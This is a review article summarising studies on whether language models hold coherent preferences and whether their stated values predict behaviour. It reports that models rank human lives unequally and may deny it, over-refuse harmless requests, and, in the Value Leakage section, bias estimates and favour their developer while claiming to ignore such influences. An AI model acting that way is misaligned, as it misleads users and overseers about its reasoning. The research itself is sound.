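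Some models picked "A" or "B" regardless of what it stood for, a position bias that also affects questionnaires. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format forces a choice. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first, but its choice depended on the content when the sum was $10,000 or $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 split, which improved the fit for a wide range of models. Averaging can also hide a weak preference, because a model that slightly favours the car but has a stronger habit of answering "A" would look indifferent too.

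### Coherence and scale

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted its more frequent choice in 92.0% of a separate set of pairs. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced the model with a random chooser, the figure was 50.3%. They also looked for cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled contained one.

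Both results improved with capability, as measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation between a model's MMLU score and the accuracy of its fitted utilities was 0.76. More capable models also valued gambles at closer to the average utility of their possible outcomes, as standard decision theory prescribes. Their utilities were also more alike, perhaps because companies train their models on much the same text.

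Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. Accuracy in predicting choices within new pairs averaged 94.4% and was at least 88.9% for every model and subject. However, offering models the outcomes they had ranked highly did not make them work better.

The rankings also stayed similar under the kinds of changes that shifted GPT-3.5's position on the political compass. Mazeika and colleagues translated the choices into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the choice after a long software-engineering task. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. Individual outcomes can still shift when the overall correlation is high,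 so this is a looser check than counting the propositions on which a model changed sides.

### Exchange rates

The claim about Japanese and American lives requires another step. Here each outcome is a quantity of some good, such as a number of lives from a particular country. After fitting utilities as before, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to each good X:

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity, b is the utility of a single unit, and a sets how quickly utility rises with quantity. The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10.

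The exchange rate between two goods is calculated from the quantities at which they have equal utility. If both utility curves have the same slope a, one unit of X is worth e^((bX − bY)/a) units of Y. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the quantity. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons made in both directions so that the rates are reciprocal, then express every rate relative to one reference good.

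On this measure, GPT-4o placed lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny these rankings when asked about them directly.

The size of these exchange rates is hard to interpret because a large rate can reflect a strong preference between countries, a weak response to the number of lives, or both. In an invented example, a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan, so one Japanese life is worth e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, American lives. But if every standard deviation is 1, the model would choose the Japanese group only 79% of the time when both groups are the same size. If the slope a were 0.25 instead, the model would respond less to the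 number of lives. Its choices between equal groups would stay the same, but the exchange rate would rise from about 10 to about 100.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't specify the starting state of the world, so it is also unclear what the model is choosing between. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured, for instance, might assign low utility to news of a cure. The same ambiguity affects comparisons of lives saved in different countries. A report that doctors saved ten people from a disease implies that ten people had caught it, which is expected in some countries and worrying in others. A model could prefer reports from countries where the disease is expected, even if it values people in all countries equally.

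GPT-4o may still have the bias, because a model indifferent to nationality would have no obvious reason to produce such a steep ranking. But the rate of "ten American lives for one Japanese life" comes from a fitted curve, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* finds that such rates also change with the writing task.

### The objection that utility functions come cheap

Some philosophers think that fitting a utility function to someone's choices proves very little. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites Yoaav Isaacs for the point that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices, whether or not the function predicts anything.

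Utilities can't fit every pattern of choices. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, for example, no set of numbers reproduces its choices. The formula in *Utility Engineering* has 1,000 adjustable numbers, two for each outcome, but it has to account for almost nine times as many pairs. It fitted the random chooser's choices poorly, so its good fit to the models' choices rules out the idea that they were answering at random.

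Fitted utilities can predict a model's choices well even if those choices don't reflect its values. A program that always chooses the shorter of two sentences would never choose in a cycle, and fitted utilities would predict its choices almost perfectly, but few people would say that it values brevity in the way people value their health. Translating and rewording the options would reveal the problem, because the program's choices would change with the length of the sentences. GPT-4o passed those checks. But a model that predicts which of two pieces of news most people would rather hear would also pass them, because its ranking would be stable and transitive in every language.

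Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed the text. The probes performed near chance on the smallest Llama model they tested and much better on a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's result makes it less likely that the ranking is only a product of the fitting procedure. But a model that had learned what people generally consider good news would contain the same kind of signal.

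The separate pairs used to check the fit are also an easy test in one respect, because they recombine the same 500 outcomes. A utility function is useful if it predicts choices when the outcomes or the questions change, and three studies from 2026 test whether it does.

### Improving an outcome step by step

Suppose a model chooses A over B. If someone improves the feature that makes A attractive, the model should choose the improved A over B too. Otherwise its choices form a cycle, in which it chooses A over B, the improved A over A, and B over the improved A.

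To test this, Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 identify the feature that makes each one better or worse. Claude then wrote three less desirable versions and three more desirable ones, forming a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. If the outcome were a town getting a new clinic, the feature might be the quality of care, and the ladder would run from a barely functioning clinic to an outstanding one. Of the 146 ladders, 100 remained after GPT-5.5 checked them.

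Each model then chose between each step on a ladder and each of the same 30 comparison statements, with 20 trials per pair, half in each order. That makes 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model. For each ladder and comparison statement, the answers give a curve of seven win rates, one per step. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next, and a model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass. The table shows the results for the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, alongside two other measures.

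| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never fall | Curves with a detectable upward trend | Correct when comparing two steps directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 25.3% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 58.2% | 76.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 54.1% | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 74.3% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 41.3% | 77.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 58.6% | 66.3% | 99.4% |

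Reasoning raised the score at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Size helped much less consistently, since Mini scored higher than the full model both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that more capable models are not automatically more coherent. They suggest that distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one, but they did not test this.

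The score ignores the size of the dips, so it can't show how much of the shortfall is real incoherence. A curve that falls from 0.50 to 0.45 at a single step, a difference of one answer in 20, fails just like a curve that falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If the 20 answers at each step were independent, a model with true win rates of 0.50 and 0.55 at neighbouring steps would show a dip between them about a third of the time by chance, and every curve has six places where this can happen. The actual noise was probably smaller, because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should usually make identical prompts give the same answer. They also report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

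Their other measures suggest that the models mostly follow the ladders. The best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls accounts for an average of 93% of the variation in win rates, although such a curve can fit seven points fairly easily. They also used a ladder's steps to predict held-out choices. Given one trial that the ladder statement won and one that it lost, they predicted a higher chance of winning for the trial it won about 92% of the time, compared with about 66% when the steps were shuffled.

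The score is too lenient in another way, because a completely flat curve passes. If a comparison statement always beats all seven versions of the clinic, the clinic's win rates are all zero and never fall. Those choices are coherent, but they provide no evidence that the model can keep the steps in order. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a detectable upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with an upward trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of its apparent benefit may come from flatter curves.

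The ladders are another possible source of error. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended feature. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed at every step, 22 were clearly flawed, and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones if they passed the other checks. They acknowledge that the models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring steps, in which case a dip reflects the ladder more than the model.

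This is unlikely to explain the whole result for GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, it picked the better step in 99.0% of direct comparisons. Even if all its mistakes involved neighbouring steps, which make up 6 of the 21 pairs on a ladder, it would have got only 3.5% of those wrong. Yet most of its curves dipped somewhere when the same steps were compared with unrelated outcomes, so its preference for the better step did not carry over reliably to other choices. This limits what its utilities can predict, even if 41.3% overstates the problem.

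Ajayi and colleagues also report that models did worst on personal freedom and religion and best on life and species. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. But there were three ladders on personal freedom, one on religion and four on life and species, so the pattern could easily come from the particular statements used.

### Price, scope and income

In the ladder experiment, one language model wrote the steps and another judged whether they were in the right order. Economic theory can supply the order instead. Alexander and Kling gave six models a water-quality referendum from a survey of American households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. Water quality is graded from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). One policy improves every area by one level, another brings every area up to at least Level 3, and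 the most ambitious brings them all up to at least Level 2. Each policy applies to the household's own watershed, a similar one elsewhere, or a region about 25 times larger that includes the household's own.

Alexander and Kling varied the annual tax from $20 to $3,000 and the household's income from $35,000 to $200,000, and collected ten votes for each combination. They defined a policy's value as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the model's votes were yes. Before the second round of the experiment, they recorded their predictions about income and the larger region.

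Support should fall as the tax rises, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and some other models failed this price test. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time even at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o recommended a yes vote less often at higher prices when the watershed was elsewhere, but recommended one at almost any price when the watershed was the household's own.

The scope tests require a model to value a larger benefit at least as highly as a smaller one contained within it. Raising all water to Level 2 includes everything achieved by raising it to Level 3, and the models almost always valued it at least as highly. The only exception, from Haiku, was small enough to be noise. All the models that Alexander and Kling could score also valued a distant watershed less than the household's own.

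The larger region contains the home watershed, so cleaning all of it should be worth at least as much as cleaning the home watershed alone, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the region a lower value in five of eight comparisons. In the clearest case, at an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5 valued one improvement at $1,620 a year for the home watershed and $919 for the entire region. This resembles a dip on one of Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, but a badly written step cannot be the cause here, because the larger policy includes the smaller one by definition.

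The income test requires that a household's willingness to pay not fall as its income rises. No model failed in any of 69 comparisons, but many passed by default because their value for the richest household exceeded $3,000, the highest tax offered.

The table compares people with GPT-4o and with the two models that passed every test, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. It gives estimates from a curve fitted to the votes, for a one-level improvement at an income of $75,000. The human figures are averages from the original survey.

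| Respondent | Own watershed | Watershed elsewhere | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $316 | $165 | $300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
| GPT-4o | $3,156 | $936 | $2,524 |

People also valued the region slightly less than their own watershed, although the difference is within the margin of error. On this point, the two newest models look more consistent than the people who answered the same survey. Alexander and Kling argue that a model should meet a stricter standard because it acts as an adviser. A person who gives such answers may be struggling with a hard question, but an adviser who recommends paying less for a strictly larger benefit has made a mistake.

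Even for an adviser, though, the tests check only whether a value moves in the right direction. Doubling every value in the table would change none of the comparisons between columns. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as recommending paying up to 2% of income for the local watershed, half as much for a distant one, and a little extra for a larger region or a bigger improvement. Those answers would be coherent even if they were not based on what clean water is worth to the household.

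The newest models' values rose with income, as people's do, but more steeply. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, they rose by 1.0% to 2.2% for each 1% rise in income, while studies of people usually find a rise well below 1%. A model advising households this way would steer richer ones towards much larger payments than people in their position tend to choose.

### Whether one utility function fits different questions

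Some software agents ask a language model how much a user would pay for something, then use the answer to choose on the user's behalf. The model estimates the user's values from a written description. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce such estimates.

Ford and colleagues asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, they presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. They assume that the utility of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, and place no other restriction on what an item can be worth.

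Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $500 for a flight listed at $360, and at most $420 for one listed at $220. The first flight would leave the user $140 better off, and the second $200. The user would therefore be indifferent between them if the second flight cost $60 more. If the model, when asked directly, says the second flight would have to be $20 cheaper for the user to be indifferent, its answers conflict on both the size of the difference and which flight the user should buy.

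Ford and colleagues wrote three descriptions of a user's preferences for each type of item, which gave nine groups of questions. They asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each, to average out random variation. For each group, they found the dollar values that best reproduced all the average answers and tested whether the remaining error was too large to be due to chance. Five models failed this test in all nine groups. Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four, but this does not make it more consistent, since it had the largest error of any model on hotels. Its answers may have varied more from one call to the next, which would make contradictions harder to distinguish from noise.

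The remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. Part of this gap may come from the design, because each group of flight questions had 19 adjustable values to fit 38 average answers, while each hotel group had only three to fit 23. A utility function with more adjustable values can fit inconsistent answers more closely, so the small error for flights is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears.

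Most of the inconsistency was between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, the direct answer differed from the one implied by the separate prices by more than chance would explain in 20 to 42 of the 48 comparisons. The two answers implied opposite choices in only one to six of the 48. Ford and colleagues also compared a direct answer about two offers with the sum of two smaller steps through a third offer. Those answers disagreed less, and implied opposite choices in at most four of 96 comparisons.

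An agent that only picks the better of two offers would therefore seldom be misled by how it phrased the question, while one that uses the dollar amounts to bid or negotiate could be misled often. Ford and colleagues studied estimates of a user's preferences, not a model's own choices, but their point that a consistent order does not guarantee consistent amounts also applies to *Utility Engineering*. A 92% success rate at predicting which outcome GPT-4o will choose is good evidence that its preferences have an order, but little evidence that it values one life as much as ten others.

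People also name different prices when the question changes. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results cannot show whether the models are less consistent than the people they would shop for.

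## Whether stated values predict what models do

To test whether a model's stated values predict its behaviour, researchers need to measure what the model says it values or prefers, and separately measure how it behaves in another task. So far, models' self-descriptions have predicted their behaviour poorly, and offering models outcomes they prefer has not made them work better. But their preferences predict some of the advice they give, and values can also shift estimates that users cannot easily check.

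### Dilemmas and gaps in written rules

A model can express both honesty and kindness in a reply unless the two conflict, so researchers write dilemmas that make values conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that other researchers had compiled from Claude's conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 write user requests for which no reply could fully satisfy both values. Because a neutral question is easy to answer vaguely, they added two versions of each request in which the user already leans towards one of the values. In one dilemma, an internet company that serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas must decide whether to charge the poorer customers less. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 argued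 strongly for fairer prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value in a pair, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and a judge model matched each model's reply to a point on that scale. A scenario's disagreement score is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the models. Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced a significant difference between at least two models, and over 70,000 divided most of them.

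Zhang and colleagues count a disagreement score of 1.5 as high. Six models scoring 6 and six scoring 3 would give 1.5, but eleven models scoring 6 and one scoring 0 would give about 1.7, so a high score can mean a broad split or a single unusual model. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from the other models most often. Grok 4 was more willing to answer requests that other models treated as harmful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless ones.

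When models from different companies disagree, the companies may simply want different things. Disagreement among models that one company trained on the same document is more informative, because the document may not settle the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore had three judge models check replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Where the five disagreed least, all of them failed the check in 0.7% of scenarios. Where they disagreed most, all of them failed in 9.7%. (A reply failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.)

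If five very different replies all fail, there may be no reply that would pass. For some requests, the Spec's instruction to "assume best intentions" conflicts with its safety rules. If a user asks for risky information that has a legitimate research use, providing it breaks the safety rules and refusing breaks the instruction. In other cases, the Spec was too coarse to separate good replies from merely acceptable ones. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun and only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed all the replies.

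The judges also interpreted the rules differently. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 approved a reply that supplied one because nothing in it was false, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked it as breaking the rule on factual accuracy because it left out established science. Over 5,000 replies, any two judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time.

Disagreement between models is more useful for finding where a gap might be than for proving that one exists. Even in the most divisive scenarios, at least one OpenAI model passed about 90% of the time. Difficult requests could also increase both disagreement and failures without any contradiction in the rules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining and other parts of training contribute to the differences between models.

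### Questionnaire answers against choices and advice

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values models say they hold with the choices they make in dilemmas. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts on dilemmas about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers sorted the twenty actions into five multiple-choice questions. The resulting dataset, VALACT-15K, contains 15,000 questions. Two experts checked a sample of 50 and correctly identified the action that matched a given value 91.3% of the time.

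Ten models and 47 Americans answered the questions and filled in the 40-item PVQ. Each American answered about 110 questions. Huang and colleagues calculated how often respondents chose the action for each value, then compared these ten rates with the ten PVQ scores. The correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so PVQ scores predicted choices only weakly in both groups.

Both correlations are imprecise because they rest on only ten values. For a correlation of 0.32 across ten points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Testing ten models adds little precision because their choices were almost identical, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between any two models. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with people's average choices, even though individual people differed greatly from one another. One possible reason is that some of the actions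 were better advice. A cautious plan may suit someone in debt whatever the adviser values most, so a model could recommend it without rating security highly on the PVQ.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether four models could act on a value they were given. The models were right 88.7% of the time when asked to pick the action that best reflected a particular value. They did worse when asked to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, with the largest drop, 6.6%, in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance. But people who care about achievement don't always take the most ambitious option, so some of the apparent errors could be realistic role-play.

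A fairer comparison would match each questionnaire item to situations that involve the same behavior. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, did this for items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. For example, they took an item about trying to see things from the side of someone who has upset you and reworded it to say that the model recommends doing so. They then generated requests for advice in which the user could either act this way or not, and kept the 2,262 that three human reviewers all approved. The 25 models replied in their own words but were told to commit to one course of action.

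The models' self-reports still predicted their recommendations poorly. For instance, models often endorsed thinking before acting, then recommended the impulsive option. Some of these cases may be reasonable exceptions to a general rule, but a mismatch between the subjects of the questionnaire and the scenarios is a less plausible explanation here than in VALACT-15K.

Other ways of measuring preferences have the same problem. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the general principles models state with their forced choices in specific situations, and finds that a minor change in prompt format can often reverse the choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the one-off decisions economists use to measure people's concern for others. Models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in those decisions than their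 moves in strategic games implied.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Human questionnaires could fail simply because they cover things that don't vary much between models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the researcher Juan Manuel Contreras replaced them with 300 items about habits that do vary, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Contreras reversed about half of the 240 direct statements, which helps cancel a tendency to agree with everything. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras kept 100 of the direct statements, which formed five traits with high reliability.

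Contreras then gave the models 20 everyday prompts that invited these habits without requiring them, and collected 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to and engages with the request) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
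| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, confident, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, extra offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

On average, the models' self-reports had almost no relationship with the traits people saw in their replies. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because Contreras calculates that the ratings were reliable enough for a perfect questionnaire to correlate with them at 0.55 to 0.78. The failure is clearest for guardedness, because people and AI judges agreed most on that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

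Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but the margin of error includes zero. Self-reported verbosity also had a correlation of only 0.12 with word count, so models that called themselves wordy did not write noticeably longer replies.

The responsiveness results matter for other research because many studies use language models as judges. Self-reports of responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings, so a researcher with only the AI ratings would have concluded that self-reports worked reasonably well. The difference is barely statistically significant and comes from a single test, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

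Contreras measured conversational habits, not values like benevolence, and 25 models are too few to estimate any one trait precisely. But the study makes it harder to attribute the weak relationship between how models describe themselves and how they behave to questionnaires designed for people. Contreras suggests that training may shape how a model describes itself without making that description accurate.

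### Offering models outcomes they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models and found that utilities fitted to a model's forced choices predicted its further choices with 94% accuracy. They then checked whether the same utilities predicted how well the model performed.

For each model, the researchers chose two outcomes on the same subject, such as countries or policies, one from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. They told the model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund the first outcome if its entry won. A second prompt was identical except that the sponsor would fund the other outcome. The model wrote an entry for each prompt. The entries were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three judge models compared the two entries without seeing which outcome the sponsor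 had promised to fund for each.

If the utilities reflected something the models would work for, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, and those entries won 51.2% of the rest, which is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons to check that the method could detect a difference.

| Difference between the two prompts | Share of wins for the first |
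|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Request for maximum effort, against no request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The effect of asking for effort shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could recognise better work. Asking for effort made essays 17 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added 0.3 words. Preferred outcomes still did not improve the essays when the models could reason before writing. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

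The result for harmful outcomes complicates this because it shows that a promised outcome can affect a model's work. In three of the four subjects, even the outcomes a model ranked lowest were good, such as saving one person of a particular religion or one cockroach. A model that worked equally hard for any harmless cause would show no difference between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes in these subjects. The fourth subject, policies, is a better test because the models ranked measures like a nationwide abortion ban near the bottom. But even there, larger gaps in utility did not reliably lead to more wins.

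Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences are not evidence of goals that motivate a model. This matters because some of the preferences are disturbing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, reports that the models rated people from sub-Saharan African countries as much more valuable than people from Western European ones. The experiment found no sign that a model would write a worse essay because of such a ranking, but it didn't test whether the ranking would affect the model's advice.

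### Donation advice and refusals

Models' preferences have predicted their advice better than their other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models from two companies, which they do not name. They listed 72 entities that could receive donations and asked each model which it preferred in every possible pair. They then ranked the entities using Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players by their wins and losses. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to.

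The ranking from this advice correlated with each model's own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models were not told to follow their own preferences, although the question about pairs described the decision as subjective.

The models often refused to choose, so the researchers repeated each question until they got an answer, up to 100 times. Questions about entities the models preferred less took more attempts, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing depending on their preferences. They called the donation a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals about their most preferred entities. For their least preferred entities, they gave that reason in 51–61% of refusals and cited the need to stay neutral in 27–30%.

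The correlations for advice may exaggerate how much behaviour the preferences predict. Asking which recipient a model prefers is very similar to asking which one deserves a donation, so the near-perfect match could show that two measures of the same thing agree (convergent validity) rather than that preferences predict a separate behaviour (criterion validity). In a revised abstract, Slama and colleagues report that advice still followed the model's preferences when simulated users had their own priorities, whether those matched or conflicted with the model's. The refusals are better evidence of a separate behaviour, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. But a controversial entity might rank low and also trigger a refusal learned in training, without either causing the other.

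Slama and colleagues also had models do work that benefited the entities, much as Zhou and Ackerman did. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after being told that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model was slightly less accurate when it preferred the entity, and the other two showed no clear difference. Slama and colleagues detected no effect on harder tasks that required web searches or hacking, but they tested only ten entities per model on these tasks and could have missed a small effect.

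Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their experiments can't distinguish. Training for helpfulness may mask a model's preferences by pushing it to do well for every user. If so, the preferences could reappear in ambiguous tasks or in models with less of this training. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text that are strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to affect much else.

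Biased advice does not necessarily change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), models shared their own donation preferences more often than human advisers did. Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to a model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

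### Values that influence answers silently

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' values affect answers that should not depend on them. They asked models for their most accurate estimates of obscure quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and used each model's median answer as a threshold. They then asked again, adding that the user had made a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above the threshold and to a bad cause if it wasn't. Another version swapped the causes.

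If a model ignored the bet, about half of its estimates would fall on the side that helps the good cause. The bias is 2(p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates on that side, so an unaffected model scores 0 and a model that always helps the good cause scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means around 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, so 58% of its estimates did.

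Betley and colleagues also checked whether the models disclosed this influence in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Nobody can tell whether a single estimate is biased, so the researchers used totals to calculate the minimum number of biased estimates that came without disclosure. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side. The bias is 0.8, which implies that the bet changed about 80 of the 100. If 30 of the 90 mention that the bet might matter, then at least 50 of the biased estimates came without disclosure, even if all 30 that mentioned it were biased.

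Qwen and Gemini models often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause. Claude models tended to insist that they were ignoring the bet while revising their estimates until they crossed the threshold. In one example, any estimate below 40 million spots would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, described 48 million as its honest answer, and ended at 36 million.

Other tests were closer to ordinary use. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when the user was considering one in another company. In another test, a user weighing a job offer asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which is a reason to accept a job that looks dull. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of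 replies when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI in either test, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

These tests show that something unrelated to the question affected the answers, but they provide little evidence about whether *stated* values predict behaviour. Betley and colleagues mostly infer the values from the bias itself, so "a preference for Anthropic" describes the result as much as it explains it. Their test on leisure activities avoids this problem because the models first rated 100 ways to spend a weekend in Los Angeles, on a scale from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a user then asked them to choose completely at random between two of the activities.

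GPT-5.5's ratings of activities correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each one. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could use the exact time as a source of random numbers, and to 0.14 when it could flip a virtual coin. Models using the clock often looked up the time before deciding which numbers would count for which activity. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, at maximum reasoning, showed no bias. The ratings could reflect a model's judgment of what is good for the user rather than its own preferences. Betley and colleagues found that preference ratings usually explained the choices better than ratings of what is good for the user, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out this explanation.

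### Where preferences show up

A model's preferences seem to matter most when a reply depends on judgement and is hard to prove wrong. There is no correct recipient for a donation, and few users could check an estimate of how many spots a giraffe has. Preferences seem to matter less when a model answers a question about a passage, probably because the question has a right answer and training rewards the model for finding it no matter who benefits.

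Essays fit this pattern less neatly because, like estimates, they have no answer key. But a preference can change an estimate by moving one number past a threshold, whereas it would have to make a whole essay better to improve it. Effort may still depend on preferences in some settings. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The transfer was itself the outcome, while Zhou and Ackerman's models worked on essays or translations for a reward unrelated to the content.

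The studies also make different comparisons. Contreras asks whether models that call themselves more guarded than other models really are. Slama and colleagues ask whether a single model gives better treatment to the entities it prefers. A model's preferences could predict its own choices perfectly even if its self-description were useless for comparing it with other models. Questions about particular entities or activities are also much closer to the behaviour being tested than statements about general habits are. Similarly, psychologists find that a person's intention to do a specific thing is a better predictor of whether they do it than a broad personality trait is.

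### Pleasing the user and recognising a test

Sycophancy could explain some of these results even if the models don't prefer one outcome over another. A user who makes the giraffe bet would presumably rather give money to a good cause, so a model might give a convenient estimate to please them. Betley and colleagues tested this with a version in which the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would pick the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause, so sycophancy may account for some of the original bias. It is less likely to explain the answers about the AI bubble, because someone investing in OpenAI would welcome a low probability just as much as someone investing in Anthropic.

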